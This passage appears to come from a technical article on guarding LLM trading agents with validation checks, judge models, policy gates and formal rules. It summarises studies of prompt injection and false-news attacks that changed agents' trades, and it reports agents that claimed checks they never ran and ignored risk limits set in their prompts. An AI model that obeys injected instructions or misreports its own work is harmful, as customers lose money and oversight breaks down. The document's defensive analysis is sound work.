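There is more agreement on the remedy, which is to let the model reason in free text before it fills in the schema. In Fan's tests, this recovered 80 per cent of the loss for Haiku and 87 per cent for GPT-4o-mini. Requiring a tool call in every reply can stop the model from reasoning first. GPT-4o-mini solved 60 per cent of the hard maths problems in free text but only 10 per cent when it had to answer through a tool call, because it went straight to the call. An agent that has to call the order tool in every reply could have the same problem, unless its model reasons before it generates the visible reply.

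### Three wrong orders that fit the schema

The right order for $1,000 of XYZ at $50 a share is 20 shares, but all three orders in this table also fit the schema.

| Order | Cost | Error | What a check needs to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 shares of XYZ | $50,000 | dollars written in the share field | the customer's amount and a rough price |
| 100 shares of XYZ | $5,000 | share count based on an old price | the customer's amount and a current price |
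| 20 shares of XYY | about $1,000 | wrong company | which company the customer meant, and its symbol |

The 1,000-share order is the easiest to catch. The model copied the dollar amount into the field for the number of shares, so the order is worth fifty times what the customer asked for. Even a check that uses a price 20 per cent too low would value the order at $40,000, far above the $1,000 requested. A cap on order size could also stop this order without using the customer's instruction.

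The 100-share order is harder to spot because $5,000 is an ordinary trade for many accounts. Suppose the model used a price of $10 from before a reverse split, in which the company merged every five shares into one. The model correctly calculated that $1,000 buys 100 shares at $10. A check that uses the same $10 price also gets $1,000 and passes the order. If it is a market order, it then fills at about $50 a share. To catch the error, the check must get its own price from the broker and confirm that the price is recent.

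The third order names XYY, another company on the agent's list of permitted stocks, which also trades at about $50. The total is right, so the order passes every calculation and size limit. If the customer typed the symbol XYZ, a program can compare it with the symbol in the order. If they typed the company's name instead, the program also needs a reliable list that matches names to symbols. In the tests by Kang and colleagues, for example, instructions mentioned "Moutai" and the model had to supply the code 600519.

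### Comparing the order with its sources

Ordinary code can catch all three errors if it has the customer's instruction as data. The most reliable way to get that data is a form in which the customer picks the stock and enters an amount in a box marked "dollars". When the customer types a sentence instead, a model usually has to extract the stock and the amount. If that model misreads "$1,000" as 1,000 shares, it can make the same mistake in both the extracted instruction and the order, and the check will miss the error because the two match. It is safer to extract the instruction once, have the customer confirm it, and check every later order against the confirmed record.

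Some instructions have no single correct reading. In one example from Kang and colleagues, an investor wants to buy 100 shares of Moutai while the price is "reasonable". They label this as a complete market order in their hand-made answer key, but elsewhere in the paper they treat the price as missing and expect the model to ask for it. When an instruction is this vague, the program should ask the customer.

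A program can also check the figures behind an order. If the customer's rule is to buy after a 2 per cent fall, the program can fetch yesterday's close and the current price and calculate the fall, instead of relying on the percentage in the model's explanation. If the model bases a trade on a company's quarterly profit, the program can look up that number in the company's accounts.

These checks work for amounts, symbols and conditions that a programmer can define. They are much less useful for an instruction such as "avoid companies in legal trouble", which requires someone or something to interpret the news.

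### A second model as judge

For instructions like that, a developer can use a second model as a judge. The judge reads the instruction, the proposed order and some evidence, then accepts or rejects the order.

People who checked such verdicts on other kinds of agents mostly agreed with them. In *Beyond Task Completion* (2026), 89.3 per cent of 150 verdicts were accurate. In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026), human reviewers agreed with 41 of 50 verdicts on single steps and 43 of 50 final verdicts. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a study of coding agents, found that judges agreed well with people on simple checks, such as file access, but struggled to assess whether an agent had followed its instructions, because that meant tracking every action through a long log. A judge of a trading agent would face a similar task if the customer's instruction covered weeks of trades.

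Judges can also mistake a description of an action for the action itself. *OmniStepBench* (2026) reports 143 cases in which a judge gave credit that the record of the agent's work did not support, often because the agent's text was plausible. A judge could make the same mistake with a trading agent that generates "I have confirmed the current price" without requesting a quote.

A judge's overall accuracy can hide how often it accepts wrong orders. Suppose 50 of 1,000 orders are wrong, and the judge accepts all the right orders and half of the wrong ones. It is correct 97.5 per cent of the time, but 25 wrong orders still go out. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) therefore recommends measuring how often the judge accepts actual errors. It adds that using a different model as the judge helps only if the two models make different errors, and that a judge helps most when it reads evidence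 the agent did not use. A judge that sees only the old $10 price has no evidence that an order for 100 shares is wrong.

*Judges Follow the Reference* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well seven judges assess individual values in tool calls. On two sets of multi-step tasks, one of them financial queries, the judges accepted correct values 23 to 36 percentage points less often when the values did not appear in the dialogue they could see. In another test, Ma and colleagues hid the source of the correct value and left a wrong value in view. Four judges then scored correct values above wrong ones only 40 to 49 per cent of the time, slightly worse than guessing.

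A judge with this bias towards visible numbers could prefer the $50,000 XYZ order to the correct one. The number 1,000 appears in the customer's instruction, but the judge has to calculate the number 20 from the price.

Ma and colleagues improved the judges by having a separate model read the full history, without seeing the proposed value, and write a note of what the value should be. With this note, the four judges ranked correct values above wrong ones at least 98 per cent of the time in the same test. But the judges also tended to follow the note when it was wrong. On two sets of tasks, replacing the note's correct value with a wrong one cut the judges' acceptance of correct values by 15 to 57 points. Ordinary code can check a share count, so that check does not require a judge.

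The largest general-purpose model in these tests had 27 billion parameters, and a stronger judge might do better. Even so, Ma and colleagues advise sending high-stakes calls to a person or to a check that does not rely on the judge, and they name trades among the calls with real effects. *AgentTrustCI* (2026), which describes software tests for agents, similarly proposes giving the judge an advisory role at first, while keeping the fixed rules and comparing the judge's verdicts with human ones. In a trading agent, the judge might be allowed to refer a doubtful order to the customer, but never to release an order that the fixed rules have rejected.

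## Limits enforced outside the model

The checks described so far are meant to catch wrong orders. Fixed limits on the size, price or frequency of orders restrict how much the account can lose when a wrong order gets through. These limits belong in the policy gate, which every proposed order must pass.

### The policy gate

The gate treats the model's order as an untrusted request. It ignores the model's explanation and reads only the symbol, side, quantity and price. It then gets the account's cash, holdings and open orders from the broker, along with a recent price, and applies its rules. *Execution Is the New Attack Surface* (Borjigin, Stadnyk and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate for crypto trading that can allow an order, block it, or limit it by sending a smaller or safer version.

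The gate works only if the agent has no other route to the market. If the agent's program holds the key to the brokerage account, and the model can run code, the model can send an order straight to the broker. The gate should therefore hold the key, and the key should permit as little as possible. *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes a 21-day event in which 3,505 agents traded crypto tokens with their owners' money. The agents' key let them swap one permitted token for another, but not withdraw funds or change the settings. Someone who took over an agent could have made it trade badly, but could not have sent the money to their own account.

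Developers can sometimes use an existing gate instead of building their own. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) describes spending limits and lists of permitted actions as standard parts of the leading toolkits for crypto agents. A developer who uses one of these toolkits depends on its code being correct.

### Limits written in the prompt

Models often don't comply with limits set in the prompt, such as never holding more than 15 per cent of the account in one market, although such limits are easier to set than those outside the model. *Beyond Forecasting* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) summarises a test called Prediction Arena, in which six leading models each traded $10,000 for 57 days on Kalshi, an exchange for bets on future events. All six lost money, between 16 and 31 per cent. They frequently ignored the advice about risk in their prompts. The only risk controls that held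 were in code. These were a 15 per cent cap on any one market and a check that the account had enough money for the trade.

Small changes to a prompt can alter its effect. Before their event, Barton and colleagues tested a prompt containing a sentence about the 2.3 per cent fee on every trade. The model cited fees in 3 per cent of its reasoning when that sentence was in the eighth paragraph, and in 74 per cent when it was in the first. In other tests, 57 per cent of decisions to sell cited rules that did not exist, such as a "Rule A", until the developers reworded the prompt.

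The same research group later ran agents that traded perpetual futures, contracts that track an asset's price and never expire. Traders usually hold them with *leverage*, meaning the position is larger than the money behind it. At five times leverage, a 10 per cent fall in the price costs half of that money. If the money nearly runs out, the exchange closes the position, which is called liquidation.

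*What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) reports on 6,400 leveraged positions, most of them in practice accounts at live prices. The researchers tried requiring the models to calculate how far the price could move before liquidation. The models stated the figure in 45 per cent of the turns that opened a position, but doing so did not change the size they chose. Positions with a stated figure ended in liquidation 5.8 per cent of the time, compared with 1.2 per cent for the others, probably because models tended to state it when they were already trading aggressively. Median leverage was five in both the calmest and the most volatile markets. The researchers concluded that the fix has to be in the code that places the order.

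### The limits as formulas

In this table, *q* is the number of shares in the order, *p* is a recent price that the gate fetches for itself, and *V* is the account's current value. In the examples, the account starts the day with $10,000 and XYZ trades at $50.

| Limit | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Order value | *q* × *p* ≤ cap | cap of $2,000, or 40 shares of XYZ |
| Position share | (value held + open buy orders + *q* × *p*) / *V* ≤ cap | 25 per cent, or $2,500 in one stock |
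| Price band | *p* × (1 − *b*) ≤ limit price ≤ *p* × (1 + *b*) | *b* of 3 per cent, so $48.50 to $51.50 |
| Daily loss | (value at start of day − *V*) / value at start of day < cap | 5 per cent, so no new positions after a $500 loss |
| Leverage | (long positions + short positions) / *V* ≤ cap | 1, so at most $10,000 in positions |
| Order rate | orders in the last 60 seconds ≤ cap | 3 orders |
| Duplicates | no order with the same symbol, side and quantity in the last *t* seconds | *t* of 300 |

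The second rule should count open orders as well as the shares the account already holds. Otherwise, if the agent sends five orders for 20 shares of XYZ before any of them fills, each order passes the $2,500 limit and the account ends up with $5,000 of XYZ. The duplicate check would catch five identical orders, but not orders for 18, 19, 20, 21 and 22 shares.

A market order has no limit price, so the price band can't apply to it directly. The gate can convert it to a limit order at the edge of the band. A market order to buy XYZ would become an order to buy at no more than $51.50.

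A daily loss limit does not stop a slow decline. If an account grows to $12,000 and then loses $300 a day for six days, no single day's loss reaches 3 per cent, but the account is down 15 per cent from its peak. Wang and colleagues therefore use a drawdown limit, so their gate blocks new positions when (*W*max − *W*) / *W*max exceeds a threshold, where *W* is the account's value and *W*max is its highest value so far. The daily loss and drawdown calculations should both exclude deposits and withdrawals, or a customer who withdraws $1,000 will appear to have lost it.

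After a loss limit takes effect, the gate should normally still allow orders that reduce a position, so that the agent can sell a falling stock.

Several positions can also amount to one large bet. An account with 20 per cent in each of five oil companies is within the 25 per cent limit on each, but a fall in the oil price would hit all its holdings at once. In prediction markets, where several contracts often depend on the same event, Wang and colleagues cap the total for each event. A gate for stocks could cap the total for each industry, though someone has to decide which companies belong together.

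### The three wrong orders at the gate

With $10,000 in the account and an order cap of $2,000, the gate handles the three wrong orders from the previous section as follows.

| Order | Value at the gate's price | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 shares of XYZ | $50,000 | blocked |
| 100 shares of XYZ | $5,000 | blocked |
| 20 shares of XYY | about $1,000 | allowed |

The gate blocks the 100-share order only because it uses its own price instead of the agent's old one of $10.

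The wrong-company order also passes every limit in the earlier table. It uses a tenth of the account, its price is close to the market price, and it is the only order of the day. The limits only keep the possible loss to about $1,000.

An order for 40 shares of XYZ, twice what the customer wanted, would also pass. Lowering the cap to $1,000 would block that order, but it would also block the correct one if the price rose even slightly.

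Reducing an oversized order to the cap carries the same risk as the automatic repairs described earlier. The 1,000-share order would become a 40-share order, which is still double what the customer asked for, so the gate should block it instead.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital, a US broker that handled about 10 per cent of all trading in listed US shares, lost more than $460 million in 2012 because its software sent orders that no effective limit stopped. The software did not use AI. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes the failure in detail.

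Knight used a program called SMARS to send customers' orders to the market. SMARS split large "parent" orders into smaller "child" orders. An old feature of the program, Power Peg, kept sending child orders until a counter showed that the parent order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to another part of the program without testing whether Power Peg still worked. After that change, Power Peg, if used, would keep sending child orders even when the parent order was complete.

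In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme due to start on 1 August. The new code reused the setting that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician copying the code to the eight SMARS servers missed one. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check.

On the morning of 1 August, Knight's systems sent staff 97 automated e-mails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". The first went out at about 8:01, an hour and a half before the market opened. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

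When trading began, seven servers worked correctly and the eighth ran Power Peg. The eighth server sent child orders without stopping for each parent order it received. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the parent orders were complete, but SMARS did not receive that information.

Staff tried to fix the problem while the system was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working, which made those servers run Power Peg as well.

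In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold short another $3.15 billion.

Knight needed limits on totals, because the average trade was for only about 100 shares and a cap on the value of each order would not have helped. The simplest limit would have compared the shares leaving SMARS with the shares customers had ordered, but the SEC found that Knight had no such control. Knight also had no procedure for halting SMARS when it behaved abnormally.

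Some of Knight's limits could not block orders. The unwanted shares collected in an account with a limit of $2 million, but Knight had not connected that limit to the software that sent orders. The unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second over the 45 minutes, so a working limit could have stopped the orders almost immediately. Knight's main risk monitor showed positions only after the trades and sent no automatic alerts. It also did not display the limits, so staff had to know them, and its figures were delayed on busy days.

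Knight also had controls that checked the 212 parent orders before they reached SMARS. Those orders were fine, and the error arose afterwards in SMARS, the last program before the market. A trading agent's gate can fail in the same way if other software splits, retries or converts orders after the gate approves them.

Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under a rule requiring brokers to control such risks.

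### Options need a limit on the possible loss

A customer who buys shares can lose no more than the order's value, but a customer who sells an option can lose more. A put option gives its buyer the right to sell shares, usually 100, at a fixed price called the strike. The seller of the put receives a payment and must buy the shares at the strike if the buyer chooses to sell.

Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs*, give an example with two puts on the same stock. The agent sells a put with a strike of $100 and buys one with a strike of $95, for a net credit of $1 a share. The bought put protects the account if the stock falls below $95. If the stock is worth *S* when the options expire, the loss per contract is

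100 × [max(100 − *S*, 0) − max(95 − *S*, 0) − 1].

Without the bought put, the middle term disappears.

| Share price at expiry | With the bought put | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| $105 | gain of $100 | gain of $100 |
| $97 | loss of $200 | loss of $200 |
| $95 | loss of $400 | loss of $400 |
| $80 | loss of $400 | loss of $1,900 |
| $0 | loss of $400 | loss of $9,900 |

The largest possible loss rises from $400 to $9,900, which is 99 per cent of a $10,000 account. Both figures assume a credit of $1. The agent would collect a little more if it did not buy the 95 put, so the largest loss would be slightly below $9,900.

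An ordinary cap on order size would not catch the change. Both versions involve one contract of the 100 put, and both bring money into the account. A gate that measured the order by its price would record about $100, far below the $2,000 cap. The agent's view of the stock is also the same, since both positions profit if the price stays above $100.

The problem is worse for calls, which give the right to buy, because a trader who sells one without owning the stock or another call has no maximum loss. If the trader sells a call with a strike of $100 for $1 a share, the loss per contract is $4,900 if the price reaches $150 and $19,900 if it reaches $300.

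If all the options are on one stock and expire on the same day, code can calculate the exact worst-case loss. Plotted against the share price, the loss is a series of straight lines that change direction only at the strikes. The gate therefore only needs to calculate the loss at a share price of zero and at each strike, then check whether the loss keeps growing above the highest strike. In the example, it would calculate the loss at $0, $95 and $100. It can then reject any order that would raise the worst-case loss above a cap or make the possible loss unlimited.

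The calculation has to cover everything the account would hold after the trade. Suppose the agent has both puts and sends an order to sell the 95 put. Because the account owns that put, a gate that always allows orders to close a position would accept the order. But the sale would remove the protection and leave the account exposed to a loss of thousands of dollars.

Something similar can happen if the agent sends the two puts as separate orders and only the sale fills. Wang and Saxena recommend that brokers calculate the maximum loss for each part of an order as well as for the whole. If a broker applied that rule strictly with a $2,000 cap, it would reject the protected position too, because the sold put alone could lose $9,900. Alternatively, the agent can send both parts as a single order so that neither can fill alone, as one of the open-source projects in their study does.

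### A gate for crypto trading, tested on past prices

Fixed limits are the same on a quiet day and in a crash. Borjigin and colleagues, three of whom work at the company True Trading, designed their gate to tighten its limits when conditions worsen. It calculates each limit as

limit = default × market factor × account factor × trust factor.

The market factor falls when prices swing widely or trading is thin. The account factor falls after losses. The trust factor falls when the agent uses an add-on from a doubtful source or when a monitor has detected injected instructions.

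In one example, an agent using an untrusted add-on asks for five times leverage in an extreme market. The gate multiplies the default maximum of three by a market factor of one third and a trust factor of one half, which gives 0.5. The gate does not go below one, so the final limit is one, as it would be without the trust factor. Trust does affect the maximum order size. A market factor of 0.5 and a trust factor of 0.4 cut it to 20 per cent of the default. The gate also imposes a waiting period before the next order, which by default is 120 seconds in an extreme market.

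Borjigin and colleagues tested the gate on three months of past Bitcoin and Ether futures prices from the Binance exchange, covering September to December 2025. They also injected orders that broke the agent's intended policy, for example by exceeding a cap or using a forbidden market.

| Version | Largest drawdown | Injected orders that got through | Time added per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 46.4% | 100% | 1.3 microseconds |
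| Ordinary fixed limits | 11.8% | 88.5% | 1.9 microseconds |
| Limits that tighten with conditions | 3.3% | 76.0% | 2.5 microseconds |
| Full gate, including trust | 3.2% | 72.8% | 10.3 microseconds |

Fixed limits accounted for about 80 per cent of the reduction in drawdown. Tightening them in response to market conditions accounted for nearly all the rest, and the full gate's extra checks barely changed the drawdown. A developer with little time would do well to start with the fixed limits.

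The gate was much weaker against deliberate attacks, and even the full version let through nearly three-quarters of the injected orders. According to Borjigin and colleagues, it usually caught orders that exceeded a cap or used a forbidden tool. Most of the attacks that got through depended on timing or market conditions, and the gate often reduced doubtful orders instead of blocking them. When tuning the gate, the researchers had also accepted any settings that let through up to 80 per cent of attacks, as long as they blocked no more than 20 per cent of legitimate orders. The full gate blocked no legitimate orders in the test, so stricter settings might have stopped more attacks without blocking too many legitimate orders.

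The strategy lost money on average with and without the gate, though less with it. Shrinking every position would also reduce a losing strategy's losses, so the drawdown figures don't show that the gate separated good orders from bad ones. The test also covered only two assets over one period, in a simplified simulation of the exchange.

Wang and colleagues came closer to separating these effects, but with a much smaller sample. They replayed bets from an agent on the prediction market Polymarket, with the stake fixed at $10. The 58 bets that the agent's forecasts favoured lost 10.7 per cent of the money staked. Their gate rejected 16 of those bets because of old data, low confidence, thin trading or too much exposure to one event, and the other 42 lost 4.7 per cent. Since every stake was the same, the improvement came from which bets the gate rejected. With so few bets, though, a handful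 of results could have produced it.

### Proving that each order complies

Errors in a gate's code can make it fail, and a firm with hundreds of rules may struggle to show that they work together. *Type-Checked Compliance* (Rashie, 2026) proposes writing the rules in Lean 4, a programming language that can check mathematical proofs.

In this design, a compliance officer writes a rule in English, such as a ban on trades above 10 per cent of the firm's available daily capital. Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, translates the rule into Lean and corrects the translation until Lean accepts it. When an agent later proposes an order, the gate turns it into a mathematical claim that the order satisfies every rule. The gate blocks the order unless Lean can verify the claim.

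With $10,000 of capital, the correct XYZ order gives the claim 20 × 50 ≤ 0.10 × 10,000, which is true because both sides equal 1,000. The 100-share order gives the claim 5,000 ≤ 1,000, which is false and so has no proof.

For a rule this simple, one line of ordinary code gives the same answer. Proof is more useful for claims about a whole set of rules. Rashie cites Cedar, Amazon's language for controlling access to computer systems. Amazon used Lean to prove that a Cedar rule forbidding an action always overrides a rule permitting it, whatever order the system evaluates them in. A trading firm could try to prove that no combination of its exceptions lets an order exceed the cap, which testing thousands of sample orders could not establish.

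Rashie argues that existing tools are inadequate for this job. Rashie describes the validation package Guardrails AI as fast and deterministic but logically shallow. It can use Pydantic to guarantee that a quantity is an integer, but not that the quantity complies with a policy that depends on the account's borrowing and current capital.

That is true of a schema, but a custom validator that is given the account's balance and the current price can apply a cap as exactly as Lean can. Its weaknesses are that the agent's program may bypass it or may ignore a failure, which the package's default setting allows. A Lean gate avoids these weaknesses only if every order has to pass through it, and a gate in ordinary code can meet the same condition.

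Both kinds of gate also depend on the information they receive. If the gate uses the old price of $10, Lean will correctly prove that 100 shares cost $1,000. It would also approve the 20 shares of XYY. Rashie's claim that a firm using the system would be "absolutely impervious to regulatory violations" is therefore too strong.

Rashie estimates that each check would take about 5 microseconds, based on Amazon's tests of Cedar, which measured how long the Lean version took to evaluate an access request. Checking a proof about a trade is a different task, and Rashie reports no trading experiment. Speed would not give the proposal much of an advantage, because the ordinary fixed limits tested by Borjigin and colleagues added about 2 microseconds, and a language model often takes seconds to generate an order.

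Rashie identifies translation as the system's main vulnerability. Lean can check that a rule is valid code and that an order satisfies it, but not that the rule means what the compliance officer intended. An attacker who influenced the translation could get a forbidden action approved. A rule can also be mistranslated by accident because its wording is ambiguous. For example, "Trades exceeding 10% of available daily capital" could refer to each trade or to the day's total. If Aristotle applies the limit to each trade, an agent could spend the full $10,000 in ten orders, each with a valid proof.

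Research on translating mathematics into Lean shows that valid code can still be an unfaithful translation. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) tested eight systems on 227 university-level statements. Lean accepted 87.2 per cent of one system's translations, but only 57.7 per cent also passed a judge's check of their meaning. Human reviewers confirmed that most of the difference came from real translation errors. The gap was as small as 1.3 points for another system, and for two of the models most of the apparent errors were the judge's mistakes. A strong model may therefore translate simple trading rules well, but the firm still has to check that each translation matches the original rule.

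One way to check that a formal rule keeps the meaning of its English source is to translate it back into English. Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, had models turn Texas traffic and wildlife laws into formal rules, translate those rules back into English, and then formalise the English again. A program tested whether the two formal versions were logically equivalent. Rules that failed the test showed 1.4 to 2.5 times as much change in meaning as rules that passed. A model that misreads an ambiguous phrase the same way each time can still pass, so passing is evidence that the translation is right but doesn't prove it.

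*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) adds a check for missing rules. Its system splits the written policy into numbered requirements and links each formal rule to one of them, so a reviewer can find any requirement that has no rule. A model then describes each rule in English without access to the original wording, so it cannot repeat what the rule was supposed to mean.

A programmer can write the rules for the seven limits in the earlier table directly, without a model to translate them. Whoever set the policy can then test the rules with sample orders just below and just above each limit. With $10,000 of capital, two $600 orders on the same day would show whether the 10 per cent rule applies to each trade or to the day's total. If the second order passes, the rule applies to each trade.

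## False news, tampered data and corrupted records

Suppose an account holds 40 shares of XYZ, worth $2,000, and the agent reads a report that regulators are investigating the company's accounts. The agent orders the sale of all 40. The order fits the schema, is within the $2,000 cap and reduces a position, which are all grounds for the gate to allow it. If the report is false, the customer has sold the shares for no reason and may have to pay more to buy them back.

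The checks described so far compare an order with the customer's instruction, the account and the market price. A check can catch this sale only by testing the information that led to it.

### Where false information gets in

News and social-media feeds are the easiest inputs to corrupt, because anyone can post to some of them. In April 2013 hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted a false report of explosions at the White House. Wang and Saxena (2026) report in *Fake News, Real Crashes* that the post caused US shares to lose $136 billion in value within three minutes.

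False data can also reach an agent through tool responses. *SoK*, a survey of the security of agents that pay and trade (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), describes the Model Context Protocol (MCP) as the main route for both market data and trades. If a customer connects an outside data service, whoever runs that service can change the numbers the agent uses.

An agent's memory can preserve a falsehood after the original source has corrected it. A note saved on Monday that "XYZ is under investigation" can still prompt a sale on Friday. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, examined the public code of seven agent designs and found that four saved memories to disk and reused them without checking their contents.

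The agent may also keep a record of its own positions. That record can be wrong even without an attacker, for example when an order fills after the agent has logged it as failed.

### TradeTrap

In *TradeTrap*, Yan, Mei and colleagues (2025) corrupted each of these inputs in turn, left everything else unchanged, and measured the effect on trading. They replayed US share prices for October to agents that started with $5,000 and could trade about 100 Nasdaq stocks. They tested an adaptive agent, in which the model chose which tools to call and when, and a procedural agent, which always went through the same stages of analysis, decision and execution.

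| Altered input | Adaptive agent, unaltered | Adaptive agent, altered | Procedural agent, unaltered | Procedural agent, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 11.59% | 5.26% | no matching run | 5.83% |
| Stored trade history | 7.81% | 1.88% | 0.99% | −0.17% |
| Reported holdings | 7.81% | 9.83% | 0.91% | −61.02% |

In the news test, the researchers left prices unchanged but replaced real stories with invented crises and breakthroughs. The adaptive agent's return for the month fell from 11.59 per cent with real news to 5.26 per cent with false news. It returned 7.81 per cent with no news feed, which was better than with a false one. The run with real news was also much riskier than the run without news. At one point the agent had 80 per cent of the account in a single stock, compared with a maximum of 39 per cent without news.

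Yan and colleagues conclude that the procedural agent's fixed stages partly protected it from false news. The evidence for this is weak, because they did not run the same agent with real news. The agent also held only 27 per cent of its money in shares on average, which limits the damage from any bad decision.

In another test, a tampered price tool returned $200 for Microsoft and $100 for Apple, each about 60 per cent below the previous price. The adaptive agent spent 78 per cent of its cash on five Microsoft and nine Apple shares. The next day the tool returned $520.54 and $258.45, and the agent sold everything. On the third day the model's reasoning still listed the nine Apple shares as held, and the agent made no trade. A gate with its own price feed would have valued the original purchases at more than twice the $1,900 the agent calculated.

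The largest loss came from false reports of the agent's own holdings. The researchers made the procedural agent's records show the same holding in a stock however much it sold. The agent kept selling, and because the test allowed short sales, it built up a huge short position in a rising market. Its $5,000 shrank to $1,929. The adaptive agent's records always showed a holding of zero, so it kept buying the same stock. Its return rose to 9.83 per cent, but only because the stock went up. In a falling market, the same error would have increased its losses.

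A leverage limit could have stopped the procedural agent long before that, since its positions averaged about six and a half times the value of its account. But a gate that relied on the agent's record would have counted each short sale as a sale of shares the account owned.

The TradeTrap percentages cover a single month and leave out fees and slippage, the difference between the expected price and the price an order gets. When the researchers reversed cues in the adaptive agent's own prompt, its trades rose from 47 to 391 and its return fell to 0.89 per cent, which trading costs would have reduced further. Yan and colleagues also give only one figure for each condition, and an agent's return can vary by several percentage points between runs. A fall from 0.99 to −0.17 per cent could therefore be chance, though it is much harder to explain a loss of 61 per cent that way when the mechanism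 behind it repeats at every decision.

### Selling on one headline

In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena gave three models (gpt-5.6-luna, deepseek-v4-flash and gemini-3.5-flash) a position of 300 shares and a summary of recent prices, and asked each to buy, sell or hold. Each model answered 324 times. Half the prompts included one unsourced report that the company was under SEC investigation over its accounts.

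With the headline, Luna sold 77 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time. They nearly always sold the whole position. Without the headline, Luna never traded, and the other two sold mainly after price falls when the position was already losing money.

The researchers then replayed four hoaxes that had moved real markets. One was a fake press release from 2000 that cost the technology company Emulex $2.2 billion of its market value in 16 minutes. The others were the AP tweet, a false 2023 report of an explosion at the Pentagon, and a 2022 tweet that falsely appeared to come from the drug company Eli Lilly.

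| Item | Luna sold | DeepSeek sold | Gemini sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsourced report of an SEC investigation | 77% | 100% | 100% |
| Emulex press release | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| AP tweet, with one name changed | under 4% | 99% | 96% |
| Pentagon report | under 4% | 99% | 90% |
| Eli Lilly tweet | 0% | 25% | 97% |

The researchers changed "Barack Obama" in the AP tweet to "the President". With the original name, Gemini sold only 28 per cent of the time, and most of its other replies named the 2013 hack or called the item a hoax. Gemini had evidently learned about that hoax in training. This knowledge does not help it against a new hoax, and here it did not help even against the old one once the name was changed.

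Luna did better on the AP and Pentagon items. It chose to hold in 318 of 324 answers, and in 307 of those it wrote that the report needed confirmation. But it sold everything in response to the Emulex press release, so a developer can't count on the model to ask for confirmation before it trades.

Selling on news of an investigation can be reasonable, since the price would probably fall if the report were true. The models had no tool to check the story, and the only way to express doubt was to hold or sell fewer shares. But an agent that gets its news from a single feed can't check a story against other sources either, and when hundreds of agents react alike, their sales can crash a simulated market.

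### False facts and hidden instructions

An attacker can also plant an instruction in material the agent reads, which is called indirect prompt injection. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) attributes the problem to a mismatch of authority. Someone who writes a web page has no right to direct the customer's agent, but the model receives the page's text together with text from people who do.

False information can be more effective than injected instructions at manipulating trading agents. In *Fake News, Real Crashes*, Wang and Saxena tested an agent built on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, with 15 US stocks. False information changed 62 per cent of its decisions, and injected instructions changed 14 per cent. An instruction to ignore the trading rules conflicts with the agent's task, whereas the agent is supposed to act on company news.

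Na, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Poisoning Agentic Alpha*, found a smaller difference in the opposite direction. They tested a team of agents, built mostly on GPT-4.1, that traded Bitcoin and four US stocks at prices from early 2026. They altered 10 per cent of the sources one agent read. Instructions hidden in social-media posts changed 24 to 30 per cent of decisions to the action the attacker wanted, and invented news articles changed 19 to 22 per cent.

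Wang and Saxena counted any change to the order as a successful attack, even a cancelled purchase, while Na and colleagues required a particular action. Wang and Saxena's agent also had no tools, so instructions to misuse a tool could not work as intended. It is therefore unclear which attack method is more dangerous, and an agent that reads the open web needs protection from both.

Newer models are only partly resistant. In Wang and Saxena's tests, GPT-5 changed its decision in 45 per cent of cases under the strongest attacks, about the same as the older GPT-4o. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its decision 46 per cent of the time when the false item looked like an ordinary headline.

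A small amount of false material can be enough to mislead an agent. Wang and Saxena surrounded a single false claim with up to 240 headlines of general market commentary, and the claim still changed the decision every time, though none of the headlines contradicted it. Sua, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Contagion on the Trading Floor*, planted negative posts about Apple among the social-media posts that their agents read. When 15 per cent of the posts were false, a single agent's return over one month fell by 5.2 percentage points, while that of a system that also had separate analysts for news and company accounts fell by 0.6 points. At 75 per cent the losses were 5.4 and 4.4 points, so the extra analysts helped much less when most posts were false. The test covered one stock over one month, so its results are better evidence of the pattern than of the size of the loss to expect.

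An attack that changes an agent's decisions does not always lose money. In the tests by Na and colleagues, an attack on the agent that made the final decision changed 97 per cent of decisions, but the typical change had no effect on the account's final value. The simulated account could not sell short, so an order to sell a stock it didn't own, for example, did nothing. Accounts that allow short sales or borrowing do not have this protection.

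### Checking who published the news

An agent's program can label each news item with its publisher, time and web domain, and reject items from unknown publishers. This removes anonymous posts and crude copies of news sites. For company news, the program can also require an official filing. If a post reports that XYZ has cut its profit forecast, the program can look for the announcement in EDGAR, the SEC's public database of company filings.

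A genuine source label shows where an item came from, but not whether it is true. The four replayed hoaxes arrived through a hacked news account, fake verified accounts and a press-release service, and Wang and Saxena point out that a check of the label alone would probably have passed them all. A rule requiring confirmation in official filings would have blocked the Emulex release if no matching filing existed, but it would also block accurate early reports. A company may wait weeks to announce that it is under investigation, and there is no company filing to confirm an explosion.

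Filters that read only the text of an item have a more basic weakness, because a false report of an arrest can have exactly the same wording as a true one. A filter that blocks the first will also block the second. Wang and Saxena found that their agent responded strongly to signs of credibility in the wording. Removing those signs from one false report, without changing its claim, cut its success from 100 per cent to zero. But genuine breaking news contains the same signs, so a filter that removed them would leave the agent unable to react to real events.

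### Waiting for a second source

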